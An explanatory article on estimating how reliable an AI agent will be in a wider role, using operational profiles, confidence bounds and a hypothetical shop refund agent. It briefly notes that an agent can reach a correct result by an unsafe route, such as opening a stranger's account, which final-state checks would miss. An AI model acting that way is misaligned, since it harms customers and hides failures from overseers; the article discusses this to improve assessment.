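# Extrapolating an AI agent's reliability beyond the conditions of its operating record

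## What an operating record describes

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing records. Its operating record is the log of the tasks it has done in real use, with their outcomes. When someone proposes giving the agent more to do, a good record is usually the main argument. Extrapolating the agent's reliability means estimating from that record how often it would fail in a role it does not yet have.

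People often make this judgement informally. Digital Watch, in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions with its models and its coding agent. Experienced users tended to let the agent run without approving each action, though they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. In the longest sessions, the agent ran for more than forty minutes. Those figures measure how far people trust the agent, not how often it fails or whether the next job resembles the last one. Engineers were working on both of those problems for conventional software long before agents existed.

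### Reliability belongs to an agent and a use together

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, lists mode of operation, stress level, environment and maintenance among those conditions.

The period can be a number of uses or a stretch of time. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives requirements of one failure in 1,000 demands for the reactor protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station and one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. An agent that waits for requests is more like the reactor software, so the natural unit is the task, one complete request to the agent, which the engineering literature calls a demand. Months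 of service are a poor measure because an idle agent produces no evidence. Similarly, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide for the US aviation regulator, say it hardly seems reasonable to credit software that runs only during landing with the whole flight.

An agent fails a task when the outcome breaks a rule for correct results that was fixed in advance. Its failure probability, $p$, is the chance that it fails a task drawn at random from a stated use. If failures are independent across tasks, the agent completes $N$ tasks without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. An agent with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of no failures in 100 tasks and about a 37% chance of none in 1,000. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025)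 applies this definition to language models, but only when the model starts every task in a fresh session, because memory carried between tasks would break the independence.

The words "drawn at random from a stated use" matter because a program's reliability depends on where it is used. Littlewood notes that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. He also held, in 2000, that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the existing models to predict its reliability in a different one, which is roughly what a wider role requires. On a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones remarked that most analysis tends to ignore the "specified environment" in the American standard's definition of software reliability, and Ladkin (2020)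 agreed in *What do we know about software reliability?*

Reliability depends on use because of how software fails. In a conventional program, the same input in the same state triggers a fault every time, and the uncertainty is about when such an input will next arrive. Zhao (2026) infers in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people running the same program can face different failure probabilities, because one often sends inputs that trigger a fault and the other hardly ever does. These differences can be very large. In a study of nine large IBM products that both Zhao and Littlewood cite, Adams found that about a third of the faults would each show up only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A clean record can't show whether a fault is absent or the old use almost never triggered it, and a new use might trigger it every week.

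Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of the American military's Patriot system, which its designers built to intercept aircraft and run for hours at a time. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, its operators kept it running for days to guard against missiles. An uncorrected clock drift, harmless over a few hours, built up until the system could no longer defend against an incoming Scud. The software had behaved as its specification required, but the way it was used had changed.

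### Task classes and the operational profile

A real use is nearly always a mixture of easy and hard requests. A task class is a group of tasks similar enough to be given one failure probability, and the operational profile is the list of task classes with the share of use that each takes up. If class $k$ has share $w_k$ and failure probability $p_k$, the failure probability for the whole use is the weighted sum

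$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k .$$

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this to agents and build the classes from features that predict difficulty. Their agents had to read off the hazard statements that a European register lists for a chemical. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with a single statement and failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with two or more. The experiment covered only nine substances, and three of them accounted for all 30 failures, so the exact rates mean little. Still, a laboratory that looked up mostly simple substances would probably record a very different failure rate for that agent than one that looked up mostly complicated ones. Zhao cites a similar gap for GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The same model would be right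 about 87% of the time on a nine-to-one mixture favoring the easier set, and about 59% of the time with the proportions reversed.

In a hypothetical online shop, a customer-service agent has done 10,000 tasks. The agent uses the shop's database to answer questions about orders, writes new addresses into customer records, and enters small refunds in the order system, which pays them out. A wrong answer, a wrong address or a refund that breaks the shop's policy counts as a failure.

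| Task class | Tasks | Share of use | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 8,000 | 80% | 4 | 0.05% |
| Address changes | 1,500 | 15% | 3 | 0.2% |
| Refunds under $50 | 500 | 5% | 5 | 1% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 100% | 12 | 0.12% |

The 0.12% that the shop's managers will quote is the weighted sum of the three rates above it, and it depends as much on the mix of tasks, 80% of which were easy questions, as on the agent. Refunds make up a twentieth of the tasks but produced five of the twelve failures. The agent was 20 times as likely to fail a customer who asked for a refund as one who asked about an order. If the proposal concerns refunds, only 500 tasks in the record are directly relevant. Ferrell and Ferrell warn of the same problem in aviation, where 10,000 copies of a program may be in service but only ten of them in a use that resembles the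 proposed one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition of reliability applies directly to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes failure ambiguous. It can also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed distribution of tasks to average over. The software, data and user behaviour around it change over time. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve behavioural measures for use while the field develops the formal terms.

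The objection is strongest against a general assistant working on the open web. The shop's agent has three kinds of task and a short list of tools, and the shop can check most of its outcomes mechanically. Rabanser and colleagues use τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks, which scores an agent by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. That check would still pass an agent that opened a stranger's account before getting the address right, so the failure rule has to cover the agent's actions as well as the final result. Zhao holds that such difficulties call for more careful modelling but do not change what reliability means, which seems right for an agent this narrow. The worry about the distribution of tasks returns when someone wants to extrapolate, because the log gives a measured profile of the old use only. The shop has to write the profile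 of the proposed use from other evidence.

### Five changes that a wider role can mix

A reliability claim that takes its conditions seriously is rather long. Zhao writes one out for a customer-support system that answers billing questions. For a stated population of customers and a stated version of the service, the operator accepts the system for one billing-dispute conversation only if the upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure (the highest value still compatible with the data, here at 95% confidence) lies below 2.5%. The claim holds for a stated period and within stated limits on change. The 2.5% is hypothetical, but the form is useful, because a wider role can alter almost any part of it. Five changes are worth keeping apart:

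- The mix of familiar tasks can shift. The record already contains a failure rate for each class, so the missing evidence is a forecast of the new proportions.
- The agent can receive new kinds of task. A task class in the new use with no tasks in the operating record is an uncovered class, and since it has no observed rate to reweight, the evidence has to come from fresh tests or from an argument that the new tasks resemble old ones. In aviation, Ferrell and Ferrell expect the functions in the new use to be a subset of those already in service.
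- Its surroundings can change, meaning the tools, permissions, data, human checks and other systems around it. A mistake that a clerk used to catch may now go straight through, and only observation of the agent in the new arrangement can show how often that happens.
- The stakes can rise, that is, the size of the loss that a failure can cause. The failure probability may stay exactly where it was while the tolerable level drops, and it takes more data to demonstrate a lower level.
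- A new version can replace the agent. The record then belongs to its predecessor, and its value depends on evidence that the two behave alike.

The method of judging failures can also change, though it isn't part of the role. If the shop replaces its human reviewers with an automated judge, the measured failure rate may change even though the agent hasn't.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written reliability claim for each deployed agent, with a list of changes that ordinarily void it. The list includes a new domain, a class of action with heavier consequences, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model or of the software that runs it. It omits a shift in the proportions of familiar tasks. This is a gap because customers can cause such a shift without anyone's approval, for instance by returning more goods after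 Christmas.

The shop's managers propose two steps. The first is to send the agent more refunds of the kind it already handles, which changes only the mix of tasks, provided the extra refunds resemble the old ones. The second is to let it grant refunds of up to $5,000 through a payment tool. The agent would then move money itself, whereas until now it has only entered requests in the order system. Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how far they can be undone, and they class internal record entries as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. The largest possible refund also grows a hundredfold. The proposal probably adds new kinds of task too, since a $3,000 claim can involve partial returns, disputed deliveries or organised fraud that a $40 claim seldom raises. If the supplier updates the underlying model in the same month, the managers will have made all five changes after discussing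 only one of them.

The shop does better to take them one at a time. It first checks the log, because missed failures would distort every later calculation, and works out what it can conclude from 12 failures in 10,000 tasks if nothing changes. Next it describes the old and new uses as operational profiles. It can then recalculate the failure rate for a larger share of small refunds and see which large refunds fall outside the record and need separate evidence. If engineers have been fixing faults, the shop can use reliability growth models (formulas fitted to past failures) to test whether the failure rate will keep falling. After that it considers the payment tool and the larger sums, and then how much the old evidence should still count after so many changes. The shop can then widen the role in stages, collecting new data while the possible losses are small, before it decides whether the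 record supports the role the managers asked for.

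## Checking the record and calculating what it shows if nothing changes

### Auditing the log

The 12 failures in the shop's log are the ones somebody noticed and wrote down. The usual calculations treat such a count as correct, which means assuming that whoever judges the outcomes reports a failure if and only if there was one. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) states this assumption explicitly. The shop should find out how close its log comes to meeting it.

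A check of the record can begin with when its failure rule was set. If staff decided case by case, after a complaint, whether a refund had broken policy, the failure count depends on their leniency as well as on the agent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) fix the rule for a correct decision in advance and apply it independently of the software's own score. By that standard, the agent can't mark its own tasks as resolved.

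The record can also miss errors that nobody reports. Customers will complain about a refund that is too small, but probably not about one that is too large. Crash statistics are similarly incomplete. The robotaxi company Waymo cites an official US estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The shop can estimate how many errors it missed by re-checking a random sample of the tasks it logged as successes.

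Human corrections hide failures too. If a clerk fixes a refund before the system pays it, the customer gets the right amount and the log may show a success, even though the agent made an error. Salako and Muhammad describe a harder version of this problem in vehicles. When a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. The shop only needs to keep the agent's original entry next to the clerk's correction. It should also log near misses, such as a refund entered against the wrong order that the system happened to reject. The calculations below don't use near misses, but they become important if the system that rejected them is about to change.

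Each task also needs a label showing which version of the agent handled it, so that the shop can set aside tasks handled by earlier versions. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the operating environment.

Many logs record that a task failed but not how, and even a cautious method may not make up for the missing detail. Salako and Muhammad tested this with conservative Bayesian inference, which fixes only a few defensible beliefs and gives the worst conclusion compatible with them and the data. Their example is a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails in at most about one in nine billion decisions. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log can record the type of failure.

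After a single failure, knowing its type makes a very large difference. If the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing, an assessor who knew the type of failure would need about ten trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knew only that something had failed. Under weaker starting beliefs, which allowed that a good monitor might practically never make one of the two errors, no amount of correct operation would be enough. A failure that a reliable system should hardly ever produce is strong evidence that the system isn't reliable, and that evidence is lost if the log records only that a failure occurred.

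The shop's numbers are very different from these, but the same thing can happen in its log. If four of the five failed refunds were wrong by a few cents and the fifth went to a stranger, the fifth may be the most informative. When the failure types can't be recovered, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split of the failures and keeping the least favourable result. The shop has only 12 failures, so it can go back and label them.

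### The upper bound

Suppose that a task class has $N$ tasks in the log and no failures. A failure probability of zero fits those data, but so do many small positive values. If the true value were $q$, the chance of $N$ clean tasks would be $(1-q)^N$. The upper confidence bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance has fallen to a chosen small level $\alpha$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

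$$(1-q)^N = \alpha, \qquad q = 1-\alpha^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, the bound is about $3/N$ at 95% confidence, and it is about $4.6/N$ at 99%. To support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, an agent therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99% (Bishop and colleagues give 4,602). Confidence of 95% means that an agent worse than the bound would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is better than the bound.

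Bounds of this kind are now used for AI agents. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds how likely an agent is to complete a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. Completing the task is the unwelcome outcome if the task is dangerous.

By the same rule, a small audit cannot confirm a failure rate as low as the one in the log for order-status answers. If the shop re-checks 300 of these answers and finds them all correct, it has shown at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the logged successes are really failures. But the logged failure rate for that class is 0.05%, a twentieth of that limit. The shop would need about 6,000 faultless re-checks to lower the limit on hidden failures to 0.05%, so it needs an automatic comparison with its database. Only 495 refunds are logged as successes, so staff can re-check them all.

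A log with failures needs a slightly longer formula. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control software trained by trial and error, uses the standard one, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. With $k$ failures in $N$ tasks, the bound is the value of $q$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}q^i(1-q)^{N-i}=\alpha .$$

With $k=0$ this is the earlier equation. For the shop it gives the following bounds.

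| Task class | Tasks | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Address changes | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.52% |
| Refunds under $50 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 2.1% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.19% |

The bound for refunds is more than twice the observed rate because it rests on only five failures. If the audit found that staff notice only half of the wrong refunds, the observed rate would double to 2% and the bound to about 4.2%. *CORE-RL* also separates the confidence level from the tolerable failure probability. The shop has to decide whether 2.1% is acceptable, and demanding 99% confidence instead of 95% doesn't answer that question.

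### Tasks that resemble each other

Both formulas assume that the tasks are drawn independently and that the agent's use doesn't change. But real requests often arrive in related groups. When a courier loses a van, forty customers may ask about it that afternoon, and an agent that answers the first correctly will probably answer the rest correctly too.

Repeated attempts at a single task are even less independent. *LEAF* (2026) tests AI models that control robots on 40 tasks with three variants each. When fresh agents attempted the same previously failed variant twice, the two outcomes matched in 54 of 60 pairs for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for its Sonnet 5.5. *LEAF* therefore groups results by task when it compares models. In the extreme case, if 3,000 clean tasks came in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, they would count as only 300 independent tasks, and the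 95% bound would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Repeating tasks can still show whether an agent's failures are tied to particular tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts at one task. An average failure rate mixes the two, so, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. The shop could rerun its five failed refunds several times in a test copy of the order system. If the same ones fail every time, the shop has found a kind of refund the agent can't handle. The reruns wouldn't lower the 2.1%, because they add no new refunds to the sample.

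Doubts about independence can weaken the evidence from tests more than these examples suggest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add one parameter to the usual model, the probability that a failure follows a failure. At the extreme, all the tests succeed or fail together. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean run of any length, and tests after the first add no evidence.

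They also considered assessors who gave only a 5% probability to this sort of clustering. When that 5% was distributed in the worst possible way, confidence at first grew almost as fast as it would have with independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero. After an enormous number of clean tests, the more plausible explanations were that the tests had been too easy or that failures had gone unnoticed. This is a worst case and doesn't make a long clean record bad news. But re-checking outcomes and comparing the tasks with real demand can rule out those two explanations, which more of the same data can't do.

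### How far ahead a clean record reaches

An upper bound doesn't directly tell the shop how long a clean run will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated this with Bayesian inference. The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution stating what is believed about the failure probability before the data are counted, and then gives more weight to the values that predict the data well. An assessor who knows almost nothing might treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tasks, the probability that the next $m$ will be clean as well is

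$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this is just over one half. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for hours of operation, finding that a system that has run for some time without failure has even odds of running that long again without failure.

An agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure thus has about a 50% chance of completing 3,000 more without one. The chance is 90% for only about the next 330 tasks, and 99% for only about the next 30. These figures depend on how the assessor represents ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini call their own choice of prior rather unrealistic. Another common prior, which puts more weight on small failure probabilities, raises the 50% chance to about 71%, which is still modest.

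A confident prior gives a more favorable forecast, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagined a system that had run for 1,000 hours without failure and asked what an assessor must have believed beforehand to give it even odds of lasting a million hours. In two of their solutions, the assessor had to start with a 46% or 49.9% belief that it would last that long, so the test raised that belief by only 4 or 0.1 percentage points.

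### Why rare failures are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of surviving another billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see such a system fail once. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the first failure among 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average.

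Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly, because engineers can run years' worth of inputs in a short time. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time fell to 1.32 years. They didn't expect this to help with aircraft controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, and they warned that judging each answer often takes longer than producing it.

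The shop's agent is much closer to the exception, since engineers can run thousands of copies on simulated requests overnight. But someone still has to judge the outcomes, and the resulting bound applies to simulated customers, who may be easier to handle than real ones.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the failure-free formula to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way, which would take some 400 years. By the same calculation, the shop would need about 9,600 refunds to estimate a 1% failure rate to within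 20%, but it has 500.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years silly because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. He is right that a larger fleet would need fewer years, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini conceded that the calculation's assumption of an unchanging car and environment is normally wrong. He defended it as a best case, because if a record is too short even when nothing changes, a claim based on it is certainly overoptimistic.

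Large robotaxi fleets have since arrived, and by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and its figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, even though the human and robotaxi data don't match perfectly. It is still hard to show an improvement in deaths alone, because at the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would barely support a claim that the cars do better.

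Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting cars on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were driving.

### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

Besides the agent's log, the shop may also be able to consider the supplier's good reputation, a second model that reviews refunds, and ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions. Littlewood and Strigini examined the equivalents for conventional software and found that each added less than people hoped.

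If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier products, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail on the next product. Even this estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity.

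A second system helps only if it fails on different tasks. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second language model probably fails on the same confusing complaints as the first.

Proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its environment. The shop might prove that its order system rejects every refund above $50, but not that the agent has understood why a customer is unhappy. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining several kinds of evidence, which gave more confidence than any one kind alone, but not dramatically more.

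Their argument concerns extremely low failure probabilities and is weaker at the levels an online shop needs. Bishop and colleagues describe how other evidence supported a more modest claim for the Sizewell B protection software. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system for which a stronger claim could be made. The regulators accepted that figure because of the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. After the reactor was licensed, statistically representative tests supported the figure with high confidence.

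Other evidence can therefore justify a modest claim that the log alone can't, provided that someone argues for it openly. Strigini argued in 2025 that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it. Waymo similarly decides whether to release new software through a safety case, a structured argument built on tests and analysis, and afterwards uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

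From the log, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent's failure probability is at most 2.1%, and only for the same small refunds, tools and version of the agent. Even if all 500 refunds had gone right, the bound would have been 0.6%. To show with the same confidence that refunds fail no more than once in 1,000, the managers would need about 3,000 refunds without a failure, six times as many as the agent has handled. It is less certain that the 2.1% bound holds for larger refunds made through a new payment tool, and only evidence from outside the log can reduce that added doubt.

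## Describing the old and the new use as operational profiles

Both of the managers' proposals would change what customers ask the agent to do. To compare the present use with the proposed one, the shop must first draw up an operational profile for each. Software engineers developed a procedure for this in the early 1990s.

### Musa's procedure

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted developers and testers to spend most of their effort on the functions people use most. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way of finding out which functions those are. Tian (2005), in *Software Quality Engineering*, divides it into five steps:

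1. List the customers, meaning the organisations that acquire the software, and give each group of customers a share.
2. Divide the customers into groups of users, the people who actually operate the software, and merge similar users across customers.
3. Identify the system modes, which are ways of running the system that each have their own set of functions, such as business use, personal use and maintenance.
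4. List the functions, the high-level tasks in the system's requirements, and estimate how often each occurs.
5. Break each function into operations, the tasks as programmers have implemented them, and give each operation its share.

According to StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an operation ends when control returns to the system, so it is close to a task in an agent's log. The standard example is Fone Follower, a telephone system. In the part of its profile that Musa (1999) uses as an illustration, answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of use, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%.

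The early steps help because a change in who uses a system is often easier to foresee than a change in what they ask for. Suppose registered customers send 70% of the shop's requests, and 2% of those are for refunds, while people who bought as guests send the other 30%, and 12% of those are for refunds. Refunds then make up $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 12\% = 5\%$ of all requests, as in the log. If an advertising campaign raised the guests' share of requests to one half, refunds would rise to 7% of all requests even though the percentage within each group had not changed.

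Tian lets engineers weight a group by its size, by how often it uses the software or by its importance to the business. Here the weights must be based on the number of requests, because otherwise the weighted sum of the failure rates is no longer the chance that a randomly drawn task fails. The shop may care more about a $3,000 refund than about a $30 one, but it should account for that separately from the shares.

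Engineers can skip steps that would not change the profile. Tian describes a profile that he and Chruscielski built for a product used by the US Air Force and other air forces. One profile was enough because these customers used the product in much the same way and its system modes hardly differed. Tian and Chruscielski interviewed the product manager, surveyed the customers and had engineers review the result. Tian says a profile takes one person about a month on average, for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. The shop can skip the first step because it is its agent's only customer, but a supplier that quotes one success rate for hundreds of shops still needs it.

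A poor operational profile can make an otherwise sound prediction inaccurate. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes engineers who used an operational profile to direct the testing of a large industrial system and predicted its field quality from the test data. When outside users tried the product before release, its reliability differed from the forecast, which the engineers attributed to differences in operational profile. They reached this convenient explanation only after seeing the results, but they did change their testing because of it.

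### Choosing task classes for an agent

Musa's operations correspond to the functions of a program. These are too coarse for an agent built on a language model, because a single function such as "give a refund" covers requests of very different difficulty. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest defining the classes by the type of task, the difficulty of the input and the evidence available. For the shop, five features seem worth trying: the type of task, the length of the customer's message, the tools needed, whether the message is unclear about which order it concerns or what the customer wants, and the money at risk.

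Each feature should help to predict failure, and staff should be able to read it off the request before the agent starts. Musa's split between answered and unanswered calls breaks the second rule, but this does no harm in a test laboratory because the testers decide who picks up. If the shop defined long tasks as those that took the agent more than ten steps, however, that class would contain more failures simply because a confused agent takes more steps. Staff also could not count the long tasks among requests that the agent has never processed.

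Tunctürk and colleagues ran into this problem when they sorted chemicals by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is the answer the agent is supposed to find. They point out that sorting a real log would require a substitute visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

The classes must also cover every request without overlapping. A request that asks where an order is and for a refund fits two classes, so the shop needs a rule for choosing one, perhaps the riskier class. It also needs a class for requests that fit none of the others.

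The sorting has to be accurate, because a small error rate in a large class can distort the failure rate measured for a small one. If an automatic sorter mislabelled 2% of the 8,000 order-status questions as refunds, it would add 160 false refunds to the 500 real ones. The observed failure rate for refunds would drop from 1% to about 0.8%, making the agent look more reliable at refunds than it is.

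The shop should keep the agent's surroundings out of this list of features. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split the profile into a configuration profile, for how customers set up the system, and a usage profile, for what they do with it. The new payment tool then belongs in the configuration profile and the larger claims in the usage profile, so the shop can look for evidence about each separately.

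### Classes that are too coarse or too fine

A class that is too coarse can hide a change in the use. Suppose that 400 of the 500 refunds in the log were for parcels that the warehouse had already received back, with one failure, and that the other 100 were for goods that customers said had arrived damaged, with four failures. The failure rates are 0.25% and 4%, and the overall rate is the familiar 1%. Suppose also that clerks have been handling most damage claims themselves, and that under the new arrangement these claims make up 60% of the agent's refunds. The failure rate for refunds rises to 2.5%. A profile with a single class for small refunds would not show this increase, because the agent is the same and the requests still carry the same label.

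This kind of variation is common in conventional software. *Software Operational Profile vs. Test Profile* (Cavamura Jr et al., 2020) found significant differences in how people use a program even when they perform the same operations.

Splitting the classes further creates a different problem, because each class then contains too few refunds. If the shop divided its refunds by three lengths of message, two sets of tools, clear or unclear wording and three bands of value, it would have 36 classes with an average of 14 refunds in each. Fourteen refunds without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 19%, which is too high to be useful. Some of the 36 classes would probably be empty, and any that occur in the new use would be uncovered, even though the agent may have done hundreds of very similar tasks that the shop put in other classes.

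With so few failures, the shop does better to choose the features it splits on before looking at where the failures fell, using what the clerks find difficult and trials in a test copy of the order system. If damage claims were no harder than other refunds, there would be only about a 0.7% chance that at least four of the five refund failures would be damage claims. But if the shop had tried 20 unrelated features that each picked out a fifth of the refunds, there would be a 13% chance that at least one would show a pattern this strong by luck. Twelve failures can probably support only a few broad classes, split only where someone can give a reason.

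### Forecasting the new shares

According to Tian, measurement is the most accurate and most expensive source for the shares, followed by customer surveys and then expert opinion. Engineers can't measure a use that doesn't exist yet, but they can measure a similar one and adjust the result.

The shop has a similar use in its clerks' records. In the months that the log covers, the clerks handled 2,500 refunds under $50 and 250 refunds between $50 and $5,000. If the first proposal sends all the small refunds to the agent and the second adds the large ones, the profiles look like this:

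| Task class | Tasks in the log | Share now | Share after the first step | Share after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 8,000 | 80% | 64% | 62.7% |
| Address changes | 1,500 | 15% | 12% | 11.8% |
| Refunds under $50 | 500 | 5% | 24% | 23.5% |
| Refunds of $50 to $5,000 | 0 | none | none | 2.0% |
| Total tasks in the period | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 12,750 |

The first step would make small refunds' share of the agent's work almost five times as large. After the second step, about one task in 50 would belong to an uncovered class.

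These forecasts assume that customers will ask the agent for the same things they ask the clerks for. The clerks' records leave out people who gave up waiting, and some of those people may come back once replies are instant.

### Uncertainty about the shares

The shop knows the old shares from 10,000 tasks, but it may know much less about parts of the new use. Tunctürk and colleagues handle this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, named after a probability distribution for sets of shares that add up to one. The model treats prior belief as if it were a few extra tasks. If $m$ of $M$ logged tasks fall in a class, and the prior is worth $s$ tasks of which a fraction $t$ belongs to that class, the estimated share is

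$$\frac{m + s\,t}{M + s}.$$

Choosing $t$ would mean committing to a belief about use that is hard to defend when $M$ is small. The model therefore fixes only $s$ and lets $t$ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an interval from

$$\frac{m}{s+M} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m+s}{s+M}.$$

At the lower end, all the extra tasks belong to other classes, and at the upper end they all belong to this one. A common choice is $s = 2$.

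For small refunds in the log, the interval runs from 500/10,002 to 502/10,002, or from 5.00% to 5.02%. The model makes more difference for the large refunds. Last month the clerks handled 48 of them, which staff have sorted by hand:

| Kind of large refund | Claims last month | Lowest estimated share | Highest estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 30 | 60% | 64% |
| Partial return | 12 | 24% | 28% |
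| Disputed delivery | 6 | 12% | 16% |
| Several accounts at one address | 0 | 0% | 4% |

The last row, a possible sign of organised fraud, shows the method's main advantage. A simple count would give such claims a share of zero, and the plan would leave them out, whereas the interval allows for a share of up to 4%. That upper limit also doesn't depend on how finely the shop has divided the other claims, which is useful when the division is partly arbitrary.

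The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty, though, because they show the range of best estimates under different priors and leave out sampling error. With no such claims among 48, the 95% upper bound is about 6% rather than 4%. The share of small refunds in the log could also be off by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, which is about twenty times the width of its interval.

Change over time matters even more. If refunds made up 3% of requests in the quietest month and 9% in the busiest, an interval from 5.00% to 5.02% is a precise estimate of the past average but a poor guide to next month. The shop would do better to use the range from 3% to 9% in its calculations. The imprecise Dirichlet interval suits a new use with little data and a fairly steady pattern, but it doesn't forecast seasonal changes.

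### Counting cases instead of runs

The failure rates should also be given as ranges, and in small classes the estimates must draw on results from other classes. HIP-LLM, a statistical model by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, does both by arranging the uses of a language model in levels and running the calculation with a set of priors to produce a range of results. It treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent but shares information within each domain, so a language model's record in Python affects the estimate for C++. Each level has its own operational shares, so a supplier can calculate a figure for all uses, and someone who writes only Python can calculate one for Python.

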